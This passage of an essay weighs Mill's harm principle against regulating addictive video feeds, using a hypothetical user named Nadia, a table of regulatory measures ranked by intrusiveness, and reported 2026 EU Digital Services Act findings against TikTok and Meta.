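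Shaping seems to strengthen his case. The officials who would overrule Nadia have been shaped too, by their own feeds, careers and prejudices. If outside influence disqualifies her judgement, it also disqualifies theirs. And if a critic can dismiss any approval as the product of shaping, nothing Nadia says can count against the critic's view, because the happier she says she is, the more the critic can claim the app has changed her. People have dismissed the testimony of contented disabled people in this way.

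Docherty and Biega (2022), in *(Re)Politicizing Digital Well-Being*, share some of this suspicion. When someone presents a way of life as naturally good for people, they recommend asking who is presenting it and whose interests it serves. They note that opponents of votes for women in early twentieth-century Britain appealed to women's supposedly natural inferiority. They also apply the question to technology companies, which tend to treat wellbeing online as a matter of personal self-control. If users are responsible for their own restraint, companies can keep profiting from their use without answering for its effects.

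If the government does nothing, the company continues to steer Nadia, so she still isn't left to her own judgement. Mill saw a similar difficulty with gambling. He thought society had to tolerate gambling itself, but was much less sure that it had to tolerate people who keep gambling houses, since they profit from encouraging others to gamble. He found good arguments on both sides. A feed is similar to a gambling house, except that a feed is also adjusted to each user.

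Mill's objection is strongest against *preventing* Nadia from watching, and it doesn't count against *judging* that her evenings do her little good. To justify prevention, a critic would also have to show that it would work, that its drawbacks would be smaller than the harm it prevents, and that whoever imposes it has the authority to do so. Conversely, the authorities may be entitled to stop a campaign of harassment even if it does the harasser no harm.

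Some interference also carries out what users want. When an app enforces a limit that Nadia set on Sunday, it follows her instructions, though on Tuesday she may regret giving them. The students who would have paid for everyone on campus to leave TikTok for a month couldn't arrange this individually. A rule could have done it for them, but it would also have bound the students who wanted to stay.

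### How far a rule overrides choice

Mill thought a government could require sellers to put a warning on poison, because the buyer can't wish not to know that it is poisonous. But he thought that taxing alcohol just to make it harder to get differed only in degree from banning it. We can rank the measures a government might impose on a feed in the same way, from least to most intrusive:

| Measure | What Nadia could still do | Main weakness |
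|---|---|---|
| **Explain how the feed chooses videos** | Everything she does now | People may understand an influence and still give in to it |
| **Offer a feed that isn't personalised** | Use either feed | Few people may choose it |
| **Make a "not interested" button work** | Steer her own feed | It helps only if she presses it |
| **Turn autoplay off by default** | Turn it back on | The government is now steering her |
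| **Remove endless scrolling for everyone** | Watch the same videos, with a pause between pages | People who like it lose it |
| **Cap everyone's daily viewing** | Nothing, once she reaches the cap | It stops even those for whom more viewing would be good |

The button hardly overrides choice, since it makes the feed follow what Nadia says she wants. The two measures before the last one change a design that she probably never chose, though she may like it. Only the last measure stops an adult from doing what she has chosen, so it needs the strongest justification.

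The European Union's Digital Services Act uses several of these measures. It requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the serious risks their services create and take steps to reduce them. Pałka and Ilczuk argue that these duties cover individuals' mental wellbeing, public mental health, and the fundamental right to mental integrity. They think the main risks come from an advertising business that earns more when people stay longer. The Act places the burden on the company and doesn't require anyone to show that Nadia's choices are bad.

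In February 2026 the European Commission, which enforces these duties, reached a preliminary finding that TikTok had broken the Act through addictive design. Its announcement, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), lists endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations among the features at fault. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that the Commission thought rewarding users with new content could push them into "autopilot mode". TikTok called the findings "categorically false". In July the Commission reached a similar preliminary finding about Facebook and Instagram. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA* that it wants Meta to disable autoplay and infinite scroll. This would be a change of default if users could turn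 the features back on, but otherwise it would also overrule people who like them.

On 6 November 2026 the Commission also provisionally found that the way TikTok selects videos for its "For You" feed can lead people down "rabbit holes" of similar videos, including videos about sadness or body image. According to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*, the Commission thinks TikTok's existing safeguards don't work and that the company must redesign the feed. TikTok says the Commission's statements are "fundamentally inaccurate" and that it gives users direct control over what they see.

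Some of the proposed remedies would give users' stated wishes more weight than their behaviour. Antena 3's *UE cere TikTok să schimbe algoritmul care recomandă videoclipuri* reports, in Romanian, that the Commission wants TikTok to take people's preferences more seriously, make its controls easier to find, and test its algorithm regularly. The Commission also suggested that TikTok stop using viewing time to recommend videos. Mill would have little objection to controls that work as described. But following users' wishes won't necessarily protect anyone else. When researchers simulated a Twitter feed based on what readers said they wanted, it still contained about as many attacks on the readers' political opponents. Similarly, the people in Cheng's experiments preferred the flattering adviser. To protect third parties, a regulator would need a standard that doesn't come from users' preferences.

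The Act already gives people the option of a feed that isn't personalised, but only 0.2 percent of TikTok's users choose it, according to an official quoted by the Armenian news site mitk.am in *ԵՄ-ն մեղադրում է TikTok-ին «ճագարի անցքեր» ստեղծող ալգորիթմ մշակելու մեջ* (2026). Merely offering an alternative therefore changes very little. A defender of the feed could argue that nearly everyone prefers personalised videos, as most people would prefer a bookshop that knows their taste to one that shelves its books at random. But some users may not know about the option, and others may want a personalised feed that works differently.

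All three findings about design are preliminary. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, a company can examine the Commission's file and reply in writing before any final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. X received the first fine under the Act, over transparency, according to Lexology Pro's *TikTok to challenge “categorically false” DSA addictive design findings* (2026). The Commission has accused TikTok of breaking EU rules five times without fining it, mitk.am reports, and closed a case about advertising after TikTok agreed to make changes. TikTok could try to settle the case about its feed in the same way, and would then negotiate with the Commission over how much a user's "not interested" should count.
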